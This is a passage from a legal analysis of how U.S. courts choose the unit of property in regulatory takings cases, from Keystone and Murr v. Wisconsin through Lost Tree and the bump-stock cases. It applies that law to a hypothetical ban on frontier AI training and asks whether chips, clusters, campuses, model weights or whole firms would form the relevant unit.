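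Two months before *Hodel*, the coal companies in *Keystone* had offered a stronger case for severance than Penn Central's. Pennsylvania law recognized a "support estate," the interest in whatever holds up the surface, as property that people could buy and sell separately from the coal and the land above it. The companies owned much of it and argued that the state's mining limits had destroyed it entirely. The majority replied that the support estate had value only as part of a larger holding, either the coal or the surface, so it measured the law's effect against that holding. According to Robert Glicksman, in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), the majority refused to rely on "legalistic distinctions within a bundle of property rights." The four dissenting justices would have treated the coal that had to stay in the ground as a separate property because the companies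 could never mine it.

*Concrete Pipe v. Construction Laborers Pension Trust* (1993) concerned money rather than land. A company stopped contributing to a pension plan shared with other employers, and under federal law the plan's trustees charged it about $268,000 toward the workers' benefits. The company argued that this money was the relevant property and that the law had taken all of it. Justice David Souter, writing for the Court, answered that an owner cannot divide its property into the part taken and the part left, then claim a total loss of the part taken. By the company's own account, the charge equaled 46% of its shareholders' equity, a serious but partial loss.

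Owners have also tried to sever property by time. A planning agency suspended development near Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the water, and landowners claimed a total taking of those months. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court rejected the claim, reasoning that the land would recover its value when the suspension ended. It also said that defining the property by the challenged regulation was circular. The same objection applies to Penn Central's airspace and to the pension money, because each owner defined the property as only what the law affected.

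### Two lots on the St. Croix River

These decisions barred courts from dividing a parcel but left unclear how to determine its boundaries. The problem is acute when one person owns two neighboring pieces of land and a regulation affects only one of them. In a footnote in *Lucas*, Scalia had suggested that the answer might depend on whether state law recognized and protected the interest that the owner said had lost its value. The Court did not address the question directly until *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017).

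According to Garnett's *From a Muddle to a Mudslide*, the Murrs' parents bought Lot F, on the St. Croix River in Wisconsin, in 1960, put it in the name of the family plumbing company and built a cabin on it. Three years later they bought Lot E next door as an investment and left it empty. In 1975 state and county rules began to require at least one acre of buildable land for a separate home site. Lot E covers about 1.25 acres, but the terrain and other rules leave less than an acre to build on. Existing small lots were exempt unless the same person owned the lot next door, in which case the two merged. The parents gave Lot F to their four children in 1994 and Lot E in 1995, and the merger rule then applied.

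A decade later the children decided to sell Lot E to pay for improvements to the cabin, but they learned that they could not sell it or build on it separately. They could still sell both lots together, or keep them and have one house on either lot or across both. When the county refused them an exception, they sued, claiming that the rules had deprived them of practically all use of Lot E.

The appraisals show how much depended on the unit. Lot E was worth $410,000 as a separate building site and $40,000 as a lot on which nobody could build. The two lots together were worth $771,000 if the owners could sell and develop them separately, and $698,300 under the merger rule. The shares lost are:

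Lot E alone: (410,000 − 40,000) ÷ 410,000 = 90%

Both lots: (771,000 − 698,300) ÷ 771,000 = 9%

The Wisconsin courts treated both lots as one parcel and found no taking. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to three, with Justice Neil Gorsuch not taking part. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, asked whether a landowner with reasonable expectations about ownership would anticipate that the holdings would count as one parcel or as separate tracts. The test is objective, so judges give little weight to what the particular owner had in mind. Kennedy told courts to consider three factors.

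One factor, which deserves substantial weight, is how state and local law treats the land. A reasonable buyer takes account of legitimate restrictions already in force. The Murrs' lots had merged under a common type of zoning rule, and the Murr children acquired them after the rule took effect.

Courts must also look at the land's physical characteristics, including how the tracts relate to each other, their terrain and their surroundings. It may matter whether governments already regulate the area or are likely to. Lots E and F were adjacent, and their rough ground and narrow shape limited how they could be used. Federal, state and local authorities had long regulated that stretch of river.

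The remaining factor is the value of the land under the regulation, with special attention to its effect on the owner's other holdings. An empty lot can give the house next door more privacy, more room for recreation and a better view. Kennedy found evidence of this in the appraisals, which valued the lots at $698,300 as a single property. Separately, they were worth a total of $413,000, with Lot F and its cabin at $373,000 by the government's estimate and Lot E at $40,000 by the owners' estimate. He concluded that the lots formed one parcel, that a 9% loss was not a total taking, and that the owners had no claim under the Penn Central test either.

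Kennedy rejected two extreme ways of defining the property. An owner may not define it as only the portion that the regulation restricts, the mistake made in the airspace and Lake Tahoe claims. Nor may a state escape liability by using its own property law to combine everything that someone owns. Kennedy gave the example of a law that consolidated one person's land in different parts of the state and then limited development on the total.

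Kennedy rejected the simple rule each side proposed. Wisconsin wanted state law to settle the matter, which would have made the merger of the lots decisive. The Murrs wanted a presumption in favor of lot lines. Kennedy thought Wisconsin's rule would let a state regulate without regard to legitimate expectations. He objected to the Murrs' rule because lot lines also come from state law, and because owners can often redraw them to improve a claim.

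### The dissents and the charge of double counting

Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, dissented because he objected to the majority's method, though the result did not trouble him. In his view, a court should first identify the private property, then ask whether the government has taken it, and then decide how much the government owes. The Constitution doesn't define property, so courts must look elsewhere for a definition, and for land that means the boundaries drawn by state law "in all but the most exceptional circumstances." He thought judges could easily spot an owner or a state that manipulated those boundaries. He would have sent the case back for the Wisconsin courts to decide, under ordinary state property law, whether the lots were legally distinct. A court could still have considered how useful Lot E was to the owners of Lot F, but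 only when deciding whether there had been a taking.

Roberts accused the majority of counting the government's interest twice. On his account, the court first draws the parcel to fit the regulation, because an owner should have anticipated a reasonable regulation. It then measures the loss against that parcel, finds it small, and concludes that the regulation is reasonable.

Thomas also wrote separately, wanting the Court to reconsider whether the original meaning of the Takings Clause, or of the Fourteenth Amendment's Privileges or Immunities Clause, supports compensation for regulation at all. If the Court did so, it might abandon the denominator. Garnett notes that many scholars think the Takings Clause originally gave no protection against regulation, though she doubts they are right.

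Garnett makes the related charge that the test is circular. The Murrs were challenging a rule that treated their two lots as one, and Kennedy cited that rule as a reason to treat them as one. She prefers Roberts's approach but thinks he overestimated how much it would settle. The Wisconsin courts said they were applying settled state law when they merged the lots, and ordinary principles of property law don't prevent a state court from adopting a definition that favors regulators.

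Her broader complaint, a familiar one, is that a wide denominator works against large owners. A rancher barred from using 100 acres will probably lose if the ranch covers 1,000 acres, and may well win if it covers only those 100. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Murr v. Wisconsin* raises a similar worry about an "anti–deep pocket rule" that penalizes people for owning more property. It finds a partial answer in Kennedy's attention to value. If courts combine two holdings because one makes the other worth more, their reason does not depend on the owner's wealth.

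The comment also responds to the charge of double counting. A regulation can burden one of an owner's properties and benefit another. If the court ignores that benefit when it chooses the parcel, it may never consider the benefit at all, because *Lucas* seemed to bar judges from looking outside the parcel later. This is a good defense of considering value at both stages, but it does less to justify considering the regulation's reasonableness at both stages, which was Roberts's main objection.

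The circularity charge is strongest on the facts of *Murr*, where much of the evidence about the parcel came from the challenged rule. Kennedy could rely on that rule because it had been in force for about twenty years when the children acquired the lots. A government can't rely in the same way on a restriction it passes after the owner has bought the property, since nobody could have expected that restriction to define what they were buying.

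Neither side can be sure of winning on value alone. The comment gives the example of a developer who divides 100 acres into 100 lots and then finds that environmental law protects three of them. The government will say that the law affects 3% of the property, and the developer will say that it makes three properties worthless. If leaving those lots wild raises the price of the other 97, the government has a good argument for using the whole development. If it doesn't, the developer will say that the necessary relationship between the lots is missing. The comment advises courts to treat the relationship as neither necessary nor sufficient, which is faithful to the opinion but leaves the parties with little idea of who would win.

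### When severance has worked

The Federal Circuit faced this kind of dispute well before *Murr*. In the 1950s the company Loveladies Harbor bought about 250 acres on the New Jersey coast for $300,000, according to an earlier opinion in the case by Chief Judge Smith (1989). It had developed 199 acres by 1972, when Congress began to require a federal permit to fill wetlands. Fifty of the remaining 51 acres needed filling. New Jersey eventually agreed to let the company build 35 houses on 12.5 acres if it left the other 38.5 undeveloped. The Army Corps of Engineers then denied the company the federal permit to fill the land for the houses.

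Judge Plager's opinion in *Loveladies Harbor, Inc. v. United States* (1994) sets out three possible denominators. The government proposed the original 250 acres, of which the disputed land was only 5%, or, failing that, all the land still unsold when the Corps refused the permit. The company asked for a fixed rule that the unit is whatever land the owner needs a permit for, in this case 12.5 acres. The value of that land fell from $2,658,000 to $12,500, a nearly complete loss.

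Plager used the 12.5 acres as the unit of property but did not adopt the company's rule. He described the court's approach as flexible and gave a separate reason for leaving out each of the other pieces. The company had developed or sold the 199 acres before the wetlands law existed. It had in effect given the development rights in the 38.5 acres to New Jersey in exchange for the state permit, and Plager thought it would be "ungrateful in the extreme" to count that land against the company. The remaining 12.5 acres had lost essentially all their value, and the company received $2,658,000 plus interest.

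The government had warned that a narrow unit would encourage developers to sell their dry land before asking to fill the wet part. That fear seemed better founded after the court decided *Lost Tree Village Corp. v. United States*. In 1968 Lost Tree, a Florida developer, acquired an option on about 2,750 acres of coast. It built a gated community on about 1,300 of them, with golf courses, a hotel and a beach club, and had largely finished by the mid-1990s. The land it still owned included Plat 57, 4.99 acres of mangrove swamp and submerged land that it had bought in 1974 and then forgotten until it inventoried its remaining property in 1995. In 2002 a neighbor's project gave Lost Tree a chance to earn environmental credits toward a permit, and it applied to fill part of the swamp for a single house. The Corps refused in 2004, partly because it found that the company had already made reasonable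 use of its land.

The trial judge first took a middle course. He left out the land that Lost Tree had already sold and combined Plat 57 with Plat 55, a nearby tract ready for houses, and with scattered wetlands the company still owned. The refusal had reduced the value of that group by 58.4%, and he found no taking. The Federal Circuit reversed him in 2013, holding that the critical issue was the owner's economic expectations for the property. Lost Tree had run water and sewer lines toward Plat 55 in the 1980s while ignoring Plat 57, so it had never treated the two as one economic unit. A 323-foot strip of land connected them, but common ownership and closeness were not enough to make them a single parcel.

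With Plat 57 as the denominator, the same refusal produced a 99.4% loss. The trial judge valued the land at about $4.25 million with a permit, after deducting the cost of preparing it for a house, and at $27,500 without one. He awarded the difference, about $4.2 million, plus interest. The Federal Circuit affirmed the award in 2015, holding that the refusal was a total taking.

In *United States of America v. Lost Tree Village Corporation*, Verrilli, Cruden and colleagues asked the Supreme Court to intervene on the government's behalf. They pointed out that Plat 57, the swamp at issue, accounted for only $5,370 of the original purchase price. They argued that Lost Tree's lack of any plan for the swamp should have defeated its claim, since it had no expectations for the government to upset, but the Federal Circuit had used that lack of a plan to separate the swamp from the rest of the land.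 Under that approach, they argued, any developer could build on the easy land first and then claim a total taking of the difficult land that remained. They also suggested that Lost Tree had ignored the swamp because building there required a permit, in which case the regulation had helped define the property.

Lost Tree had answered the point about incentives in the Federal Circuit by arguing that investors do not put money into land they can't develop in the hope of winning a long and uncertain lawsuit, and the judges found this persuasive. That may be true of people who buy swamps in order to sue, but it doesn't address the government's concern about developers who already own the whole tract. Those developers have ordinary business reasons to build on the dry land first, so they can end up with a wet remnant without planning to. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

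These owners succeeded where Penn Central failed partly because they asked for a different kind of division. Plat 57 and the 12.5 acres in New Jersey were pieces of ground that someone could have owned separately and, with a permit, sold as house lots. Penn Central wanted to separate one possible use of a site from the site itself. Courts have been more willing to treat a separate thing as its own unit of property than to treat one use of a thing that way. This distinction fits most of the results better than the language about bundles does, but it isn't perfect. The air above a building can also have its own buyer, as Penn Central's lease showed, and the Court in *Keystone* refused to treat an interest as a separate unit even though it had its own deeds.

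The Federal Circuit has combined separately acquired land when the owner ran it as one project. In *Forest Properties v. United States* (1999), it joined 53 acres of upland to nine acres of lake bottom because the developer had treated them as a single venture. An owner's business records can therefore enlarge the unit as well as shrink it. A plan, budget or loan application that treats several assets as one operation would be evidence for the government.

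### *Murr* in the lower courts

*Murr* fits poorly with the Federal Circuit's older decisions. In *Lost Tree*, the court relied on the company's plans and conduct. In *Murr*, Kennedy asked what a reasonable owner would expect and relied on market values, and the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Murr v. Wisconsin* observes that the Murrs' actual or intended use of their lots played no part in his reasoning. A government lawyer could now argue that a court should decide *Lost Tree* differently, because Plat 57 adjoined other land the company owned, it was wetland of a kind that federal law already protected when Lost Tree bought it, and at least one resident told the Corps that the protected wetlands had raised the price of homes there. Lost Tree could reply that it had sold most of those homes, so the benefit went to other people. On those facts, the trial judge's original unit, with its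 58.4% loss, looks closer to *Murr* than the Federal Circuit's does. But an owner in the Court of Federal Claims can still cite *Lost Tree*, because *Murr* did not overrule it.

Elsewhere, judges have found *Murr* easiest to apply to facts like its own. Within weeks of the decision, the Fourth Circuit relied on it in *Quinn v. Board of County Commissioners* (2017) to uphold a Maryland county's rule that neighboring undersized lots in common ownership must merge. A developer had bought many small lots on an island in the county, expecting the county to extend its sewers there. *Quinn* went slightly further than *Murr* because the developer had bought the lots before the merger rule existed.

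Courts have also continued to refuse to treat a forbidden business use of a building as separate property. In *Nekrilov v. Jersey City* (2022), owners and tenants who had invested in apartments for short-term rental through services such as Airbnb challenged an ordinance that severely restricted such rentals. The Third Circuit found no total taking because they could still use the apartments profitably in other ways, such as longer rentals. Short-term rental was not a separate denominator, even though their business plan had depended on it.

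Glicksman, who welcomed *Murr*, identified several ways later owners might distinguish it. The rule merging small lots was familiar, and an unfamiliar rule would be harder to foresee. The river was an obvious place for regulation, but not every property is. Courts have little reason to combine restricted land with an owner's other holdings if the land adds nothing to them. Kennedy distrusted lot lines because owners can easily move them, a criticism that applies less to interests with firmer legal boundaries.

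*Murr* has settled very little outside land. All three of its factors refer expressly to land, and a warehouse full of equipment has no obvious counterpart to terrain or lot lines. The bump-stock and rapid-fire device cases, *McCutchen* and *Maryland Shall Issue*, came after *Murr*, but neither court used the three factors to choose a unit. They decided the cases on other grounds, such as the limits of the owners' title and whether the government had acquired anything. In a footnote in *Loveladies*, Plager had confined his analysis to land-use regulation and offered no opinion on other contexts.

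For personal property, lawyers therefore still rely mainly on *Andrus*, *Concrete Pipe* and a few Federal Circuit decisions from before *Murr*. The most useful of these is *Conti v. United States* (2002). Federal rules had banned drift gillnets from the Atlantic swordfish fishery, and a fisherman sought compensation for gear he could no longer use there. As the Federal Circuit later explained in *Lost Tree*, he could still sell the nets because a buyer could fish with them somewhere else. The *Conti* court looked at the nets themselves and did not treat his right to use them for Atlantic swordfish as a separate property.

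## Choosing the unit for chips, data centers, models and firms

The approach in *Conti* would suit chips, but an AI firm owns more than equipment. Before considering the denominator, the Federal Circuit requires a claimant to show that it held a legally recognized property interest when the government acted. A claimant who can't show this loses, however large the financial damage.

### Which assets count as property

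Chips, servers, land and buildings pass this test easily, but leases and power contracts are harder. The Supreme Court has long treated a valid contract as property, but the owner must show that the government took the contract rather than merely making it less useful. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026) recounts two claims that failed on this point. Huntleigh USA lost its contracts to screen airline passengers when the federal government took over airport security after September 11, 2001. The government had not taken those contracts, because the new rules targeted the airlines' duty to provide security. In *Taylor v. United States* (2020), a family had leased land next to an Air Force base to a wind farm developer. The developer used its option to end the lease after the Air Force suggested that the project would not get aviation clearance.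 The family lost because the government had not taken any right that they held against the developer.

An AI firm with a 20-year electricity contract would have the same trouble. The ban would leave the contract in force, and the firm would be complaining that it had less use for the power.

Expected profits are not separate property. In 1945, the Supreme Court held that the government did not owe General Motors for lost business after seizing its warehouse. A lab therefore couldn't claim the revenue from a model it had not yet trained. Expected income still counts indirectly, because it affects what a buyer would have paid for the cluster.

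Model weights depend on trade secret law for protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data that cost more than $23.6 million to produce. Congress then let the agency use such data in considering competitors' applications and disclose much of it to the public. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the data were property to the extent that Missouri law protected them as trade secrets. The Court observed that an owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and that a bankrupt owner's secrets pass to the trustee. Monsanto had a possible takings claim only for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute promised confidentiality.

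A trade secret is property only while it stays secret, so a developer that has published a model's weights has no trade secret in them for a ban to take. A developer that has kept its weights private does have property, but *Monsanto* doesn't fit its complaint very well. The Court said a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors, so it was irrelevant that Monsanto could still use its data after disclosure. A ban on running a model, by contrast, leaves the secret intact but stops the developer from using it.

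The government could also cite a footnote in *Monsanto*. The Court wrote there that if disclosure showed a pesticide was harmful and sales fell, the lost profits would not be a taking of the trade secret, because the product had become less valuable to consumers. An AI developer would answer that its customers still want the model and that the ban has stopped it from serving them.

*Modern Sportsman* gives the developer some support. One claimant challenging the federal rule against bump stocks, Slide Fire, had invented the modern version and held ten patents on it. The government argued that a patent only lets its owner exclude others, and that the rule did not affect this right. Senior Judge Loren Smith refused to dismiss the claim, reasoning that someone who can exclude others from an invention must also have a right not to be excluded from it. That reasoning is doubtful, because a patent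 doesn't ordinarily guarantee that its owner may make the product, and Musser notes that the Federal Circuit held in 2006 that patent owners could not bring a constitutional claim when the government infringed their patents. Smith's division of the property is probably more useful to AI firms. He treated the patents as separate from the 85,000 bump stocks that Slide Fire had destroyed, although the company owned both and the rule had made both useless. A developer could cite this to argue that its weights are property separate from its chips.

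### Was frontier training ever part of the title?

The government can argue that even if the chips are property, owning them never included a property right to train frontier models on them. Its best authority is the Federal Circuit's decision in *American Pelagic Fishing Company, L.P. v. United States* (2004). In 1996 the company's predecessor bought a large hull, and a Norwegian shipyard converted it into the *Atlantic Star*, a 369-foot trawler that could catch and freeze its own fish. The investment approached $40 million. Federal reports had described Atlantic mackerel as badly underfished and concluded that only larger ships could make the American industry competitive. The National Marine Fisheries Service issued the ship's permits in 1997. Later that year, Congress added a provision to a spending law that cancelled the permits and barred the ship from getting new ones. The provision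 affected no other vessel at the time.

The trial court treated the ship as the property and the right to fish with it as part of owning it, and awarded about $37.3 million for 20 months of lost use. The Federal Circuit reversed. The government had conceded that the ship was property, but the court held that owning it had never included the right to fish for mackerel and herring in federal waters, because Congress had asserted control over those fisheries in the Magnuson Act of 1976, long before the purchase. The court reasoned that other fishing companies were only enjoying a use that the government had chosen not to disturb, and "use itself does not equate to a cognizable property interest." In *Fishermen's Finest v. United States* (2023), the Federal Circuit confirmed that owning a vessel carries no inherent right to fish in those waters.

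A government lawyer would say that AI firms, too, were free to train frontier models only because nobody had yet forbidden it. If a court agreed, the firms would have lost nothing they owned, and the denominator would not matter. This argument is most dangerous to a firm that defines its property narrowly. A firm that claims the right to train can show a total loss, but a court may say it never had that right. If it claims its chips instead, its ownership is undisputed but its loss is only partial.

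But the reasoning depended on the fish, which were in waters where the United States claimed sovereign rights. The Department of Justice's *American Pelagic v. United States*, the brief that persuaded the Supreme Court not to review the decision, relied on this point and compared the company's claim to one for the loss of a permit to graze cattle on federal land. It also accepted that a permit system does not always defeat a takings claim. A firm that trains models on its own chips in its own building uses no federal resource, so it would be in a stronger position than a data center on leased federal land.

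The owner's best answer comes from a case about oil barges. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress required tank vessels to have double hulls or be retired, and Maritrans claimed compensation for 37 vessels. The government argued that the owner of property in a heavily regulated industry has no protected right to use it. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims (1998) called this a tautology, because any use would cease to be property as soon as the government regulated it. It held that the right to use a vessel was inherent in owning it and that operating a barge was not a nuisance at common law. The Federal Circuit later agreed that Maritrans had a property interest but found no taking.

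The *Maritrans* court had to distinguish *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988), which the government would certainly cite in defense of an AI ban. Federal officials had encouraged a company to spend more than $200 million on a plant to recycle plutonium, then refused the operating permit because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons. The company lost, and the *Maritrans* court read the case as a national security decision. A ban meant to prevent human extinction would have at least as serious a purpose. But nuclear plants had needed federal permission for decades before Allied-General invested, while training a large model has never required a federal license.

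Timing also mattered in the Federal Circuit's *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the earlier bump-stock case, because the machine-gun ban was older than the devices. The majority relied too on the ban's specific definition of a machine gun, which was based on how the weapon physically operates. The court said that a law merely giving an agency broad authority to regulate in the future does not limit title in the same way. The government therefore couldn't rely on a general statute about national security or dangerous technology to show that AI firms had always owned their chips subject to a ban.

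*McCutchen* assumed that the bump-stock rule was valid because the owners had not disputed it. *Garland v. Cargill* held the rule invalid in 2024. The principle survives for valid rules, but it no longer defeats the bump-stock owners' claims, and two trial courts have let such claims proceed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas did so in June 2025 in *Lane v. United States*, a case brought by a man who had owned three of the devices. It held that the government could still owe compensation for an unlawful rule because officials had issued it within the normal scope of their duties. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims allowed claims by one group of owners to continue in May 2025 and Slide Fire's in June 2026.

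Both courts rejected the argument that an order to destroy property can be a physical taking only if the government receives the property. The Federal Circuit had deliberately left that question open in *McCutchen*. The rulings decided only that the owners' allegations were sufficient, and they do not bind the Federal Circuit. Still, they make a takings claim over compulsory deletion of model weights stronger than the Maryland decision on rapid-fire devices suggested.

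If the government could not find an older statute, it could still invoke its police power, meaning its general authority to protect health and safety. Judge Evan Wallach, concurring in *McCutchen*, would have denied compensation because the government was using that power against dangerous weapons. The majority doubted that this could be a complete defense. The Supreme Court has said that the "public use" for which government may take property extends as far as the police power, so the majority asked when the government would ever have to pay if every use of that power were exempt.

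For AI firms, *McCutchen* will matter more after a ban than before it. A company that buys chips after the ban takes effect buys them subject to the ban's terms, and probably also to later rules that validly interpret those terms. An informal letter from the new agency approving a particular model might not help. In *McCutchen*, federal officials had written ten letters saying that certain bump stocks were lawful, but the Federal Circuit held that the letters created no property right because the agency had reserved the power to correct them. The charter in the Sanders-Casar bill would also not be property if the government could revoke it and the company could not sell it.

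### Six candidate units

Even if the firm bought its cluster before the ban and can establish title, a court must still choose the property against which to measure the loss. *Murr*'s factors (legal treatment, physical characteristics and effect on the value of other holdings) were written for land, so the table lists possible equivalents for each candidate unit.

| Candidate unit | Title, financing and accounts | Physical connection | Effect on the value of other holdings |
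|---|---|---|---|
| Right to do frontier training | No separate title; perhaps a project budget | Exists only through the chips | Worthless without chips, data and staff |
| One model | Trade secret; separate license agreements and access controls | Files that can move to any suitable cluster | Gives the firm's chips paid work |
| One chip | Serial number and resale price, but usually bought and financed in bulk | Removable; can run smaller models alone | Small alone, much larger in a training cluster |
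| Networked cluster | Often one order, one loan and one budget | Fast links make the chips a single machine | High for training, lower for inference |
| Campus | Deed, building permits, power contract; often its own company | Shared power, cooling and security | A power connection raises the value of every building |
| Whole firm | Consolidated accounts, many separate titles | Distant sites, sometimes connected | High between models and chips; none for unrelated businesses |

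The right to do frontier training is the narrowest unit and would make the loss total. The owner's best argument is that this right has a market price. A cloud company can charge more for thousands of linked chips reserved for a training run than for the same number of scattered chips, and the ban destroys roughly that difference. But the owner would probably still lose on this unit. Penn Central had found a paying tenant for its airspace, and the Court still refused to treat the airspace separately from the terminal. The cases on short-term rentals and fishing nets support the same result, and *American Pelagic* raises the further problem of whether the owner has title to the right at all.

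A single model is a much better candidate for the unit. A developer can license one model without selling its others, and the weights don't depend on any particular machine. If the law forbids possession, the owner has nothing left of that model. The government would reply that the unit is the whole series of models, or all of the developer's trade secrets, because the developer reuses its data, code and training methods in the next version and may be able to make a lawful model from the forbidden one. That argument is stronger where the firm treats its models as a single product, updating them under one name and one subscription, than where it spent most of its money on a single training run and the law requires it to delete the result.

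Treating a single chip as the unit mostly helps the government, even though such a narrow unit might be expected to help the owner. Each chip has a serial number and can be sold separately to a buyer who can use it for inference. This resembles *Conti*, where the fisherman could sell his nets for use elsewhere. An owner might still want to treat the most specialized equipment as a separate unit, such as network switches that few operators need except for very large training runs. The government would say that people buy those switches only as part of a cluster, much as the majority in *Keystone* said that the support estate had value only as part of a larger holding.

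For hardware, the networked cluster is the most natural unit. The firm ordered the chips together, connected them at great expense and runs them as one machine. It would add that the cluster's price reflects its ability to train, so selling it in pieces would lose part of what the firm paid for. The government might accept that unit and dispute only the size of the loss, since the chips can still do inference.

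Courts applying *Murr* consider the property's value under the challenged regulation, which creates a difficulty here. After the ban, the fast links matter less and each group of chips can work on its own, so the cluster looks less like a single unit. A court that relied on this change would let the ban define the property. Evidence from before the ban, such as the purchase order and the network design, is a better guide to what a reasonable owner expected.

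The government could instead argue that the unit is the whole campus. Land, buildings, a substation and a grid connection can serve almost any kind of computing, so including them makes the loss a smaller share of the total value. The firm may have approved the whole site as one project, which would strengthen the government's case under *Forest Properties*. The owner could point out that chips wear out or become obsolete within several years while buildings last for decades, that accountants depreciate chips and buildings separately, that different lenders may finance each, and that it could have installed the same chips elsewhere. A single training system can also extend beyond one campus, which would make the campus the narrower unit. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers.

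The whole firm is the widest unit. The government would emphasize that a lab pays for its models and chips from the same funds and earns revenue on them from the same customers. It would also cite *Concrete Pipe*, where the Court compared a pension charge with the shareholders' equity of the whole company. But that charge was a debt of the company, while a training ban restricts particular assets. Scalia's criticism of a very wide unit in *Lucas* and Kennedy's requirement of some connection between holdings also help the owner. Common ownership alone does not make a search engine's advertising business part of the same unit as a training cluster. A start-up that does nothing but frontier training might itself ask for the whole firm as the unit, since its other assets could be worth little without the forbidden activity.

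No court has had to choose among these units. The existing cases suggest that a court would most likely use the cluster for hardware, or the campus if one owner had developed and financed it as a whole, and would consider privately held weights separately. This would fit the pattern in the land cases.

### How ownership changes the unit

An integrated lab that owns its building, chips and weights gives the government its best case for a wide unit, but many AI firms don't own everything they use. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to develop Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment cost about $27 billion, part of which bond investors lent. Meta leases the whole campus, initially for four years, with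 options to extend. If it leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it may owe the venture a capped payment that depends on what the campus is then worth. The announced costs don't include chips, so we assume Meta owns those.

If Congress banned frontier training, Meta could claim compensation for its chips and perhaps for its lease. The government would want to combine them with Meta's share of the venture, since Meta runs the campus as a single operation. Meta would answer that another company owns the buildings and that outsiders own most of that company. This is a stronger argument for separation than an accounting entry would be, because outsiders bear part of the loss if the buildings fall in value. Any payment Meta owed for leaving would be harder to recover, because the government would call it a consequence of Meta's contract.

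The joint venture is a single-purpose financing vehicle, a company that exists only to own and finance one project, its campus. The widest unit the government could normally propose against it is therefore much smaller than Meta. This does not make its claim strong, because the ban would not cancel the lease and the rent would continue. If Meta later chose not to renew, the venture would be in much the same position as the family in *Taylor*, whose tenant had used a contractual right to leave. The venture could also rent the buildings to someone else for inference, and Meta's payment might cover part of any loss.

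An ordinary landlord would have the same problem without the payment to protect it. Its claim would be stronger if the statute restricted the building directly, for instance by forbidding anyone to operate a data center above a certain size.

The ban's wording also matters to a cloud company that owns chips and rents them to labs. If the ban forbids only the lab to train, the government can compare the cloud company to Huntleigh, which lost its contracts because the law had changed its customers' responsibilities. If it forbids anyone to supply computing for frontier training, it restricts how the company uses its own chips. The unit might then be the cluster that the company built for one customer, but the government would argue for the whole rental fleet if the company regularly moves customers among sites. The company's argument would be stronger if its contracts promised each customer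 a particular cluster rather than a quantity of computing from any site.

Possession alone is not enough to bring a takings claim. In *Modern Sportsman*, a retailer claimed to own 73,000 bump stocks in its warehouse. The court found that Slide Fire had supplied them on consignment and still held title, so the claim for their value belonged to Slide Fire. If a lab rents its chips, the claim for the hardware could similarly belong to the cloud company.

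A lender with chips as collateral has its own property interest, because the Supreme Court has held that the Takings Clause protects liens, which are creditors' rights against particular assets. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), suppliers had liens on unfinished Navy boats. The government took the boats, and the suppliers lost their security because nobody could enforce a lien against the government. A chip lender would be in a better position under a training ban, since it could still repossess and sell the chips if the borrower defaulted, though perhaps for much less. The government would argue that the lien remains and only the collateral has lost value. *Armstrong* would be a closer precedent if the collateral were model weights and the law required the borrower to delete them.

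Several owners could thus sue over the same campus, each with a different denominator. In eminent domain, courts usually value a property once and divide the payment among the landlord, tenant and lender. The government could argue by analogy that dividing ownership should not turn a partial loss into a total one. The analogy is reasonable when the parties have divided the rights in one object, as Penn Central did when it leased its airspace. It is weaker when they own different objects, such as a building and the chips inside it.

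### Splitting assets before a ban

These differences give firms a reason to reorganize if a ban looks likely. A lab could transfer its training cluster to a new subsidiary that owns nothing else, then claim that the subsidiary has lost most of its property. Kennedy's majority opinion and Roberts's dissent in *Murr* both anticipated this sort of maneuver, though Roberts was more confident that courts could deal with it.

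A court would probably look at when the division occurred and whether it changed anything besides the owner's takings claim. In *Loveladies*, the Federal Circuit left out of the denominator land that the company had developed or sold before the federal wetlands law existed. Meta and Blue Owl formed their venture almost a year before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and they had an ordinary reason, which was to bring in outside money for an expensive project. A transfer between two subsidiaries of the same parent a week before the final vote would be much less convincing if the same staff kept running the same chips for the same customers. A late sale to an unrelated buyer at a market price falls between these cases. The buyer would own only the cluster, but it would lose less because the price would already reflect the expected ban.

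A firm that bought its chips after enactment would face a further argument about title. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to bar a landowner's claim merely because he had acquired title after the restriction took effect. An owner could try to extend that rule to existing chips that changed hands after a ban. Extending it to chips made after the ban would be much harder, because *McCutchen* relied on the machine-gun ban being older than the bump stocks.

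## What idled compute can still do

Whichever unit a court picks, its remaining value depends on what the owner can still lawfully do with the equipment and who would pay for it. In a trial over a training cluster, the government's experts would list the jobs the chips can run, and the owner's experts would ask how many customers want them done.

### How much compute would a ban idle?

The final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of the work behind it. Before that run, a lab tests ideas on smaller models, uses existing models to write artificial training data, and trains some models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The figures were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese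 companies that had disclosed their spending in order to sell shares.

Research as a whole takes most of a leading lab's compute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares in October 2026. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of that year, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). For 2025, Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending at $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference, so research took about 60%. Research's share seems to have grown even as sales multiplied.

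These figures support two different estimates of how much compute a ban would idle. If research takes about 70% of a lab's compute and final runs take between 10% and 23% of that, a ban on final runs alone idles between 7% and 16% of the total. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different companies and years. An owner would argue that nobody pays for experiments toward a model they are not allowed to train, so the ban idles nearly the whole 70%. That argument is stronger for experiments that only make sense at frontier scale than for work that also makes existing models cheaper or safer to run, if the ban permits that work.

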